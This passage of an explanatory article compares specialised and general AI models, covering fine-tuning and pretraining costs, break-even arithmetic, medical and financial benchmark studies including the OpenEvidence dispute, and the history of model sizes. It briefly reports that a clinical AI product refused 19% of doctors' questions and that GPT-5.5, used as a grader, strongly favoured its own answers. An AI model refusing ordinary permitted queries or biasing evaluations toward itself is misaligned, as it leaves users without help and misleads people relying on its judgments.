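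Thomson Reuters also still depends on other developers to release a good base model for each new version of its own. LawNext reports that the company has changed its open-weight base nearly half a dozen times as better ones appeared. Its launch announcement mentions only "a strong open-source foundation" (Thomson Reuters, 2026), though its technical report names Qwen. The Next Web put the base's origin in its headline, *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Cursor names its base, Kimi K2.5, in its technical report and thanks the team behind it in an accompanying post, *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush).

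A specialised model can inherit its base model's biases as well as its skills, so customers have reason to ask about the base. Qwen3.5, the base for Thomson, scored 51.5% on the company's test of political neutrality. Adjusting its values raised the score to 85.3%, and the finished Thomson model scored 97.3%.

### Adding specialist text earlier

Cursor and Thomson Reuters added their specialist text after someone else had finished pretraining. A developer that trains its own model can instead include specialist text in pretraining from the start, then fine-tune on it as usual.

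Trials with models of 1 billion parameters suggest that including specialised text in pretraining works better than saving it for fine-tuning. Each model was pretrained on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% coming from a collection of chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs. Each collection had only 300 million tokens, so at 5% it was repeated about 33 times. After fine-tuning, loss on unseen text from the field was 0.8% lower for chemistry, 1.5% lower for proofs and 2.0% lower for music than in models trained on the collection only during fine-tuning.

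Those differences are equivalent to a lot of extra training, though they look small. With early mixing, a model needed only 57% to 71% as many pretraining tokens to match the best result of the usual method. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model beat one with 3 billion parameters that had not seen the collection during pretraining. On chemistry, it closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes, probably because ordinary web text already contains more material of that kind.

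Early mixing helps because general text dilutes the specialist examples. A model fine-tuned only on a small collection soon starts to memorise it, and its predictions on new text from the field get worse. When the same examples are scattered among billions of other tokens, the model can see them many more times before it starts to memorise them. It also has less to learn during fine-tuning, so it forgets less of its general knowledge.

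The drawback is the cost of pretraining. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, which many companies could afford, but Kimi K2.5 took nearly 5,000 times as many. In the trials' cost estimate, training the smaller model from scratch became cheaper than fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter one only after about a trillion tokens of use.

An organisation that needs models for several fields can share part of the training between them. Suppose it has enough compute to train on a trillion tokens and wants five models of the same size. If it trains them separately, each gets 200 billion tokens. If it spends 800 billion on one shared base and divides the rest equally, each model is trained on 840 billion, including 40 billion from its own field. Sharing more of the training gives every model a better start but leaves fewer tokens for its speciality,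 and Liew and Kato's results suggest that those tokens also improve the model less when the base has been trained for longer. The best split depends on how different the fields are from ordinary text and from one another.

### When a specialised model pays for itself

The financial case depends on how much the model costs to make, how much it saves and how many tokens it processes before something better replaces it. If it costs C dollars to make, and the general and specialised models cost p₁ and p₂ dollars per million output tokens, the break-even point in millions of tokens is:

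T = C / (p₁ − p₂)

If a company spends $10 million to make a specialised model that costs $2.50 per million output tokens to use, and it replaces a general model that costs $25, the company saves $22.50 per million tokens. It would recover the $10 million after about 444 billion output tokens, which would take about 15 months at a billion tokens a day.

For comparison, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). At that rate, 444 billion tokens is about 18 minutes of traffic, although OpenRouter's total covers all its customers and includes both the text models read and the text they write. A large software company could reach 444 billion tokens, but that would be a great deal for a single hospital.

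The break-even point moves further away when the general model becomes cheaper or better. Each row below changes one thing about the general model and keeps the specialised model at $2.50.

| The alternative | Cost per million tokens of equivalent work | Saving | Break-even point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original general model | $25.00 | $22.50 | 444 billion tokens |
| Its price falls by 23.2% | $19.20 | $16.70 | 599 billion tokens |
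| A better model needs half as many tokens | $12.50 | $10.00 | 1 trillion tokens |
| An open-weight general model costs 1/7.8 as much | $3.21 | $0.71 | about 14 trillion tokens |

The second row uses the August fall in the average price per token on Vercel's gateway, which Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. An average also falls when customers switch to cheaper models, which seems to have happened here. Combined with the July and August shares of tokens and spending, Kitson's figure implies that closed-weight tokens became about 5% more expensive. A fall in the average therefore doesn't mean that the model a company uses now will get cheaper.

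The last row is the hardest test for a specialised model. If an unmodified open-weight model can do the job, a company can get most of the saving without any training, and better answers have to justify the $10 million. Companies that compare their specialised model only with the most expensive general model make the investment look much safer than it is.

How long a model stays in use also matters. AI models have a half-life of six weeks in Vercel's data, according to *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026). If use of the hypothetical model also halved every six weeks, it would have to start at about 51 billion output tokens a week to reach 444 billion in its lifetime. With steady use for a year, 8.5 billion a week would be enough.

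A company can extend that lifetime by repeating its training on a newer base model, as Thomson Reuters does. At a saving of $22.50 per million tokens, it would have to process about 1.8 trillion tokens to recover the cost of the $40 million project, but only 20 billion to recover the cost of another $450,000 training run. It would still have to pay the engineers and lawyers who prepare the data and check the results.

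## Whether specialised models perform better in their own field

Researchers test specialised models in three ways. Some compare a specialised model with the base model it was built from, which measures what the extra training added. Others compare it with the strongest general model available at the time, which is more useful to a buyer choosing between them. Many medical studies compare finished products, each with its own documents, search software and instructions, so the result depends on much more than the model.

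A specialised model can outperform the model it was built from and still do worse than another general-purpose model. On Cursor's programming test, Composer 2 scored 25 points higher than its base model but lower than GPT-5.4. Many studies that seem to contradict each other have made different comparisons.

### Specialised models and their own bases

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) assembled 30 public medical benchmarks and tested 61 models, including six medical ones. It ranked the models by win rate, a weighted average of how often each one beat the others. The table shows the results for five of the medical models on the benchmarks with checkable answers.

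| Medical model | Base model | Base model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| MedGemma 27B | Gemma 3 27B | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| AntAngelMed | Ling Flash 2.0 | 51.7% | 55.2% |
| Baichuan-M2 | Qwen 2.5 32B | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| Baichuan-M3 | Qwen3 235B | 60.3% | 59.8% |

Four of the five specialised models outperformed their base models, but two of those gains are doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper reports win rates of 48.9% for AntAngelMed and 48.7% for its base, which would make the gain negligible. Baichuan-M2 writes out its reasoning before answering and its base does not, so its improvement may have little to do with medical specialisation.

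The strongest base model, Qwen3 235B, gained nothing on these benchmarks. That would fit Liew and Kato's finding that further training adds less to a heavily trained base, though five models trained in different ways can't establish that pattern. On open-ended questions, however, Baichuan-M3 improved on its base, with a win rate of 56.8% against 51.6%. It was also cheaper to run, because the base model wrote much longer reasoning.

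Training on a field's data helps more when those data, like hospital records, contain something that a general model has had little chance to learn. *GLoC-EHR* (2026) tests how well models predict death in hospital, a long stay and readmission from patients' records. The best model trained on such records had an average AUROC of 0.879. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. General language models without this training scored far below every trained model, and asking them to reason step by step made their scores worse.

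The trained models in that comparison included small ones and decision-tree methods, which are not language models. On another accuracy measure, several of the tree methods beat the version of GLoC-EHR that handled all three tasks at once. A hospital may therefore not need a frontier model or a medical chatbot to predict readmissions.

A large open-weight model can also learn to make such predictions. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes how researchers turned old patient records into training questions. They gave the model the earlier notes, had it predict what happened next, and used the later notes to determine the correct answer. After this training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did much better than before and slightly better than GPT-5. No one had to choose in advance which parts of the notes mattered, so another hospital could repeat the method on its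 own records.

### Specialised models and the strongest general models

The best-known early test came from finance. In March 2023, Wu, Irsoy and colleagues at Bloomberg and Johns Hopkins University described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Its training collection contained 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. BloombergGPT averaged 62.5% on five public financial tasks. The best of the three open general models it was compared with, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, averaged 54.4%.

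OpenAI released GPT-4 the same month. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan tested it on the same five tasks in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They also listed the results of smaller models that other researchers had trained for each task.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Model trained for the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
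| Judging the tone of financial news sentences | 51% | 86% | 84% |
| Judging the tone of financial posts and headlines | 75% | 88% | 87% |
| Classifying headlines about gold | 82% | 86% | 95% |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61% | 57% | 83% |
| Answering questions about company reports | 43% | 76% | 69% |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks. Its largest leads were 35 points on judging the tone of news sentences and 33 points on multi-step arithmetic questions about company reports. The comparison is inexact because BloombergGPT was never public, so the researchers had to copy its scores from the earlier paper. GPT-4 may also have seen some of the public test questions during training. Neither problem is likely to explain leads of more than 30 points.

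The models trained for a single task were still well ahead at labelling headlines and finding names. Both tasks use fixed labels with their own conventions, which are easier for a model to learn from thousands of examples than from a few in a prompt. The best method for finding names was an older statistical one, much simpler than a language model.

BloombergGPT, often cited as proof that specialisation fails, was a small model by the standards of GPT-4's time. It trained on about 569 billion tokens, which by the usual approximation took 1.7 × 10²³ operations, or about 55% of what GPT-3 had used three years earlier. The results show that financial text could not make up for a much weaker general model, but not how GPT-4 would have done with the same financial training.

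Medicine went through a similar change. Early language models were small, and *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) explains that pretraining on medical papers gave them an advantage. Then ChatGPT, with no medical specialisation, scored at or near the pass mark on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The paper looks for prompts that would get strong medical answers from a general model without extensive fine-tuning.

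Frontier models still perform better overall in more recent tests. In Medmarks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest win rate on questions with checkable answers, at 66.3%, compared with 59.8% for the best medical model, Baichuan-M3. GPT-5.2 led on open-ended questions with 63.9%, but Baichuan-M3 came third with 56.8%, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other AI models graded most of the open-ended answers, so the exact order is somewhat uncertain.

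General models also improve quickly enough to overtake a specialised model built on an older base. Baichuan-M2 beat its base, but the newer general model Qwen3 30B beat Baichuan-M2 by 55.9% to 55.2% on questions with checkable answers. Baichuan-M2 still led on open-ended questions.

The age of the models can distort these comparisons. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, most medical models did no better than several general ones. The exception was MedGemma 27B, which often came second. The paper warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work, because the models also differed in their design, generation and scale of training.

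A buyer may accept a slightly weaker model if it costs much less. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper that presents Google's MedGemma models, MedGemma 4B had one five-hundredth of the computing cost of the most expensive model in the comparison. It did especially well on medical images, where MedGemma beat much larger general models. Specialisation caused only minor losses on general tests. However, the 500-fold difference is the largest in the comparison, and much of it comes from the model's small size. An unmodified 4-billion-parameter model would be about as cheap, so a hospital needs to know whether medical training makes a model that small good enough.

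### The 2026 dispute over medical products

OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions with references to medical literature. It is free to verified health professionals because it carries advertising. A review titled *OpenEvidence* lists licensing deals with the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA Network, Cochrane and others. The company's chief executive has confirmed that its language model was trained on the full text of the New England Journal of Medicine. UpToDate Expert AI is a competing product attached to a long-established medical reference work.

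Neither company has published its model's design, base or training methods, so outsiders can't tell how much of either product's performance comes from medical training.

In December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that three general models had beaten both products on two public tests. Nature Medicine published a much-revised version on June 12, 2026, with newer general models and a third test. The scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* and the journal's *Peer Review File*.

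| | MedQA | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real clinical queries, from 1 to 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

MedQA consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US licensing exam. The study used 500 of them, so Claude's lead over OpenEvidence is three questions and could easily be due to chance. The gaps are much larger on HealthBench, a test developed by OpenAI that scores written answers against lists of criteria.

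Peer reviewers had serious objections to the first version, which had only these two tests. OpenAI had made HealthBench, and one of its models was the only grader while another got the top score. Both sets of questions were public, so the general models might have learned the answers in training. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical products' websites but sent them to the general models through a programming interface, and the two may have different hidden instructions and length limits.

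In response, the team replaced the single grader with a panel of three AI models from different companies. This only partly solved the problem, because the panel consisted of the same three general models the study was testing. The team also added 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked its internal version of GPT. Twelve doctors scored the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. One reviewer argued that this should be the study's main evidence, and the researchers agreed.

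All 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical products. Their agreement on individual answers was low, at 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, but 89% to 95% of pairs of scores were within one point of each other. The clinical products also did no better than the free AI summaries in Google Search, which scored 3.27.

The doctors' scores and comments give some idea of why OpenEvidence did badly. Its lowest mark was 2.84, for clarity. In the doctors' optional comments on low-scoring answers, OpenEvidence received 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised writing, but only 4 of the 20 about factual errors. It also received 12 of the 33 complaints about missing safety information, more than any other system. UpToDate's main problem was that it refused to answer 19% of the questions. The study found no significant difference between the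 systems in harmful content or invented facts.

A weakness that received less attention is that the team tested the systems at different times on MedQA and HealthBench. It collected the clinical products' answers between September and November 2025 but tested the general models in February 2026, which gave the general models several months' advantage. The team ran every system on the real clinical queries in February, so this problem did not affect that comparison.

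#### The opposite result

Within weeks, a second study reached the opposite conclusion. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and had 149 doctors compare AI systems' answers in pairs, without knowing which systems had written them. Each doctor judged answers to questions from their own specialty.

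The main measure was the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

The score runs from −100% for a system that always loses to +100% for one that always wins, and ties count as neither wins nor losses. The table shows the results when doctors saw the text without citations.

| | Accuracy | Clinical usefulness | Quality of sources |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 | +38.8 |
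| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 | −14.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 | −22.1 |

The win difference of +24.7 reflects which answers doctors judged more accurate, so it does not mean that OpenEvidence was right 24.7% more often. Against GPT-5.5, for instance, doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and the remaining 40% or so were ties. When only "much better" counted as a win, OpenEvidence's overall lead on accuracy fell to +9.6.

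The doctors also judged accuracy without an agreed correct answer to check against. Half of the ratings took 127 seconds or less. The doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons, which may explain part of its poor result. But OpenEvidence still had a win difference of +17.2 when its answer was the shorter one, so length can't explain its lead.

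OpenEvidence helped design the study's data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the doctors. Of the 12,000 doctors it contacted, 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation, and about half of those already had OpenEvidence accounts. The product led on accuracy in both groups, with a win difference of +33.8 among registered users and +22.6 among other doctors. None of the study's authors worked for the company. They fixed the statistical methods in advance, analysed the results without knowing which system was which, and released the questions, answers and ratings.

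#### Why the studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the real questions | NYU Langone's version of GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number of real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Doctors | 12 | 149 |
| Matched to their specialty | Not known | Yes |
| Task | Score each answer from 1 to 4 | Choose between two answers |
| Real questions public | Samples only | Yes |

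In each study, the real questions came from one type of system, specialised or general, and a system of that type performed best. Doctors may take different problems to each type. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston research centre, says he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. If other doctors do the same, each study's result could be right for the questions it used.

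The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, however, because both teams also used questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence finished at least 14 points behind every general model when AI graders applied OpenAI's criteria, but it had a win difference of +14.1 on accuracy when doctors compared the answers. OpenEvidence had probably changed between the two tests, and the general models and sampled questions weren't all the same. Even so, the reversal suggests the grading method matters a great deal.

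Feng and colleagues found another reason to be careful with AI graders. When the three general models repeated the doctors' comparisons, they usually agreed with the doctors about the best system but ranked the others differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. Combining the three into a panel did not help, as the panel's rankings had almost no correlation with the doctors' (−0.067). Vishwanath and colleagues used a similar panel for HealthBench, although theirs worked from written criteria.

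OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and said the NYU researchers had a conflict of interest. According to the company, they had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and published the study after it refused. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as required. The NYU study recommends that hospitals develop their own models, which could benefit NYU. But OpenEvidence had a much more direct commercial interest in the second study, and sent out its surveys four days after the first study appeared in print.

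The company has also been inconsistent about benchmarks. It criticised the NYU team for using MedQA, partly because other models had seen the questions (Kucharski, *Benchmark bickering*). In September 2026 it announced that its new Darwin model had scored 100% on the same test (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). Gemini had already scored 97.4%, so MedQA has little room left to separate good systems.

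Feng and colleagues have the stronger evidence about which answers doctors prefer for quick reference questions, because they had more doctors, matched them by specialty and published the data. The NYU study's advantage is that it was independent of the companies whose products it tested. A hospital choosing between these systems would do better to repeat the comparison with its own doctors' questions than to rely on either result.

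### Smaller product tests

Other medical comparisons have produced closer results. In *Battle of the Bots*, researchers gave 15 AI tools 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and the general-purpose Microsoft Copilot did best, closely followed by ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenEvidence was clearly better than only five of the other tools. One of the Nature Medicine reviewers pointed to NOHARM, a test of the safety of medical advice, in which a specialised model very narrowly beat the best general one.

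Reliable references are one of the main reasons to pay for a specialised product, or to put up with its advertising. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts. It found no confirmed case of an invented citation, though three abstracts had attribution errors. It did not check whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims, which is harder to test and matters more to a patient.

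Most tests also use a different mix of questions from the one clinicians ask. A JAMA study covered 271 million questions that US clinicians asked OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. According to a French-language blog post, *OpenEvidence* (2026), about 33.1% concerned treatment and 13.9% diagnosis, while most published evaluations concentrate on diagnosis and exam questions. Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, where mistakes are harder to spot. Feng and colleagues matched doctors to their specialties, which improves the grading but does not reproduce the situation of doctors asking questions outside their own field.

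### What would settle the question

To measure the effect of specialised training, researchers would need four versions of the same system. They would take a general model and a specialised model made from it, then test each with and without the specialist documents. All four would have the same instructions and search tools. If G and S are the scores of the general and specialised models, the effects are:

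effect of training = S with documents − G with documents

effect of documents = G with documents − G without documents

A third calculation would show whether training helps a model make better use of the documents:

extra benefit = (S with documents − S without) − (G with documents − G without)

Thomson Reuters came close to this design when it tested legal models with two sets of documents, but it compared Thomson with other companies' models and not with the base model Thomson was built on. No one can run the test on OpenEvidence or UpToDate without the companies' help. Buyers may not need the test, since they get the whole product, but an organisation deciding whether to train its own model does need it.

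The test questions should be new, so that no model could have trained on them, and come from users of both kinds of system. Specialists recruited and paid by someone without a stake in the result would judge the answers against an agreed standard. The researchers would also have to repeat the test often. Georgetown paediatrician Joel Selanikio told Spichak that medicine has no framework for continued evaluation of medical and general systems.

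Better answers may not lead to better care. Kucharski describes a study of an AI system in Kenyan clinics that covered almost 1,500 visits. The system's recommendations followed local guidelines in 99% of cases and corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. But clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes, and when they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt harmful recommendations than helpful ones. A small difference in accuracy between two models could matter less than how each product presents its advice.

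The most convincing medical test would randomly assign clinics to a specialised or a general system and compare their patients' outcomes. Suppose 10% of patients have a serious complication with one system and 9% with the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 13,500 patients in each group if they assigned patients individually, and more if they assigned whole clinics. Such a trial would be large but realistic, given that more than 700,000 clinicians use OpenEvidence each month.

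Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who works on AI in health, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of the medical systems improves outcomes for patients. Businesses can measure outcomes more easily. A bank or law firm could randomly assign similar jobs to each system, then record the total cost, the staff time spent checking and correcting the work, and the errors that reached clients. A specialised model with a lower benchmark score might still be the better choice if its mistakes were easier to catch.

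## How competition pushed developers to larger releases

General models keep overtaking specialised ones partly because their developers release new versions so often. Today those developers compete mainly on test scores, prices and how much work their agents can do unaided. For a few years after GPT-3, they competed openly on size.

The table lists models that set or approached a size record, and some smaller ones that mark a change of direction. "Developer" in the last column means the company or its head gave the figures.

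| Model | Company | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Developer |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion | 204 billion | Developer |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | Not published | Developer |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 178 billion | Developer |
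| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 530 billion | Developer |
| M6 | Alibaba | November 2021 | 10 trillion | Not published | Developer |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 280 billion | Developer |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | Developer |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | about 1.8 trillion | Not published | Estimate |
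| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | about 200 billion | Not published | Estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | about 400 billion | Not published | Estimate |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 3 trillion | Not published | Developer |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Developer |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | Alibaba | September 2025 | over 1 trillion | Not published | Developer |
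| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | Developer |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Developer |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | July 2026 | 1.5 trillion | Not published | Developer |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Developer |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | October 2026 | about 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | Developer |

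More than four years after its release, PaLM still has the most active parameters of any model here for which that number is known. Kimi K3 has five times as many parameters in total, but it uses about 208 billion operations per token, compared with PaLM's 1.08 trillion.

### Records after GPT-3

GPT-3 was ten times as large as the previous record holder, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. Over the next two years, seven other groups in the table announced even larger models, and several described theirs as the largest of some kind. Naver, a South Korean internet company, presented HyperCLOVA as Korea's first "super-scale" AI. Jurassic-1, from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, was less than 2% larger than GPT-3, and the company called it the largest model generally available to developers.

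Microsoft's announcement of Megatron-Turing NLG had "the World's Largest and Most Powerful Generative Language Model" in its title. The text added "monolithic", meaning dense. This qualification mattered because the Beijing Academy of AI had already announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters. Six months later, Google's PaLM passed Megatron-Turing NLG by 10 billion parameters, again a margin of less than 2%. The small margin could be a coincidence, since the layout of the chips also constrains a model's dimensions.

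Few people remember M6, the largest model in the table. Alibaba trained it, with 10 trillion parameters, on 512 graphics chips in ten days. According to TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese commentary from August 2026, M6 would lose to today's small open models. It was extremely sparse, and Alibaba used very little compute to train it. Months later, Chinchilla showed that even the dense record holders had too many parameters for their training data.

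### Secret sizes and smaller models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size, hardware or training compute. The technical report cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons. Competition had encouraged developers to advertise parameter counts, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to withhold GPT-4's, because a rival that knows a model's size can estimate what it costs to train and run.

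Outsiders can still estimate a model's size from its price and speed. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens and GPT-4 Turbo cost $30. GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, two to three times as many as Turbo. Larger models are slower and more expensive to run on the same chips, so Erdil used GPT-4o's price and speed to estimate that it had about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth of GPT-4's size. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

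Erdil attributes the shrinkage mostly to the cost of serving customers. Demand jumped after ChatGPT, which strengthened the case for training small models on extra text. Developers could also use a large model to produce training data for a small one, a technique called distillation. Reasoning models then made speed more valuable, because they might write ten reasoning tokens for every token the user sees. So for about two years, competition for customers made the leading models smaller.

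Erdil did not expect this to last, since better chips make larger models affordable and a larger model should gain more from long reasoning. Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4, and a 60% chance that sizes would then grow less than tenfold in three years. Nobody outside the companies can check the first prediction. For the second, growth in published sizes looks modest so far. Kimi K3 is only 1.6 times as large as Erdil's figure for GPT-4, whereas GPT-3 was about 1,500 times as large as GPT-1, released two years earlier.

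### The trillion-parameter releases

Moonshot AI helped start the new run of very large models in July 2025. Its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Alibaba followed in September with Qwen3-Max-Preview, which has more than a trillion parameters. VentureBeat's *Qwen3 Max arrives in preview with 1 trillion parameters* called the release notable because many top developers had been releasing smaller models. Alibaba publicly endorsed scaling in the full title of the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Max* (2025), which ends with "Just Scale it".

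In December 2025 the French company Mistral (2025) released Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. In April 2026 DeepSeek (2026) released V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, and the smaller V4-Flash, with 284 billion. Moonshot's K3 became the largest open-weight model that July. The company said on its product site (Kimi, 2026) that its models had been the largest open ones for nine of the previous twelve months. The announcement did not give K3's number of active parameters, but Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* puts it at 104 billion. That is more than three times K2's number, so K3 is considerably more expensive to run.

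xAI, Elon Musk's company, took a less direct route. In November 2025 Musk said that its next major model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported. The following July the company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5 instead. According to Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026), which relies on Musk's posts, it had 1.5 trillion parameters, half as many as Grok 4, and a 2-trillion-parameter successor was almost through its initial training. Musk described Grok 4.5 as "faster, more token-efficient and lower cost" than comparable models, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported.

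### Rumours about GPT-6 and Claude

The sizes reported for the newest closed models are rumours or rough estimates. In August 2026, TMTPost repeated a rumour that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters, and gave estimates of 3 to 5 trillion for GPT-5.6 and nearly 8 trillion for Claude Mythos 5. It did not explain how the estimates were made, and at one point it wrongly attributed Mythos to OpenAI.

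A published method for GPT-5.5 shows how fragile such numbers are. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, reasoned that a model has to store obscure facts in its parameters, so the number it can recall should reveal its size. Li tested 89 open-weight models of known size on 1,400 questions and fitted a line:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132

N is the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, which implies about 9.7 trillion parameters. Thompson, who compiles a table of model sizes, gives the 90% range as 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

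In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and estimated about 1.5 trillion parameters. Li's test deducts points for wrong answers, so small models that guess a lot should get negative scores on the hard questions. Li's code had raised those scores to zero, contrary to the description in Li's paper. Restoring the negative scores put small models much further behind large ones, so a tenfold increase in parameters corresponded to a gain of about 0.28 instead of 0.147. A high score therefore implied a much smaller model than before. Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions they judged ambiguous or wrong. They don't trust their own figure either, and take the gap between the two results as a sign that the method isn't ready.

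### How one large release leads to the next

Size is easy to announce because it is a single number that the developer chooses before training begins. Musk promised that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters while the model was still in training and no one could test it. The benchmark table in Moonshot's K3 announcement has 35 rows, but the model's size, "2.8T", fits in a headline. TMTPost argues that parameter counts became a yardstick because they are easy to grasp and hard to fake. They are hard to fake for open-weight models, since anyone can download the weights and count the parameters, but outsiders have to take the developer's word for the size of a closed model.

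The public seems to enjoy large numbers too. In June 2026, people on Reddit and X invented a Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat", with fake benchmark charts and, in some versions, 30 trillion parameters. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral named its real model "Le Chonk" to acknowledge the fans who wanted it to build a massive model. Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, said that still larger models would follow.

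Developers also make these announcements to investors. Musk gave the 6-trillion figure at an investment conference, where he promised "the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin". In September 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations and had to keep improving their models to justify those valuations. Anthropic has since gone public. Investors are paying for an expected lead, but a developer can show one without publishing a parameter count, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

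Developers spend the money on computing power. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million for all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the total computing power of AI chips sold is growing about 2.5-fold. If prices stay roughly level, both companies will take a rising share of the supply. Mistral has expanded on a smaller scale, from 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips for Large 3 to about 4,000 of the newer Grace Blackwell chips for Large 4. Its science team has grown from three researchers to roughly 300.

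The need to attract staff is the weakest part of this explanation. Researchers may well prefer to work where the best models and the most chips are, but a company that has fallen behind can pay them to move. In June 2025, after Meta's Llama 4 models were poorly received, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

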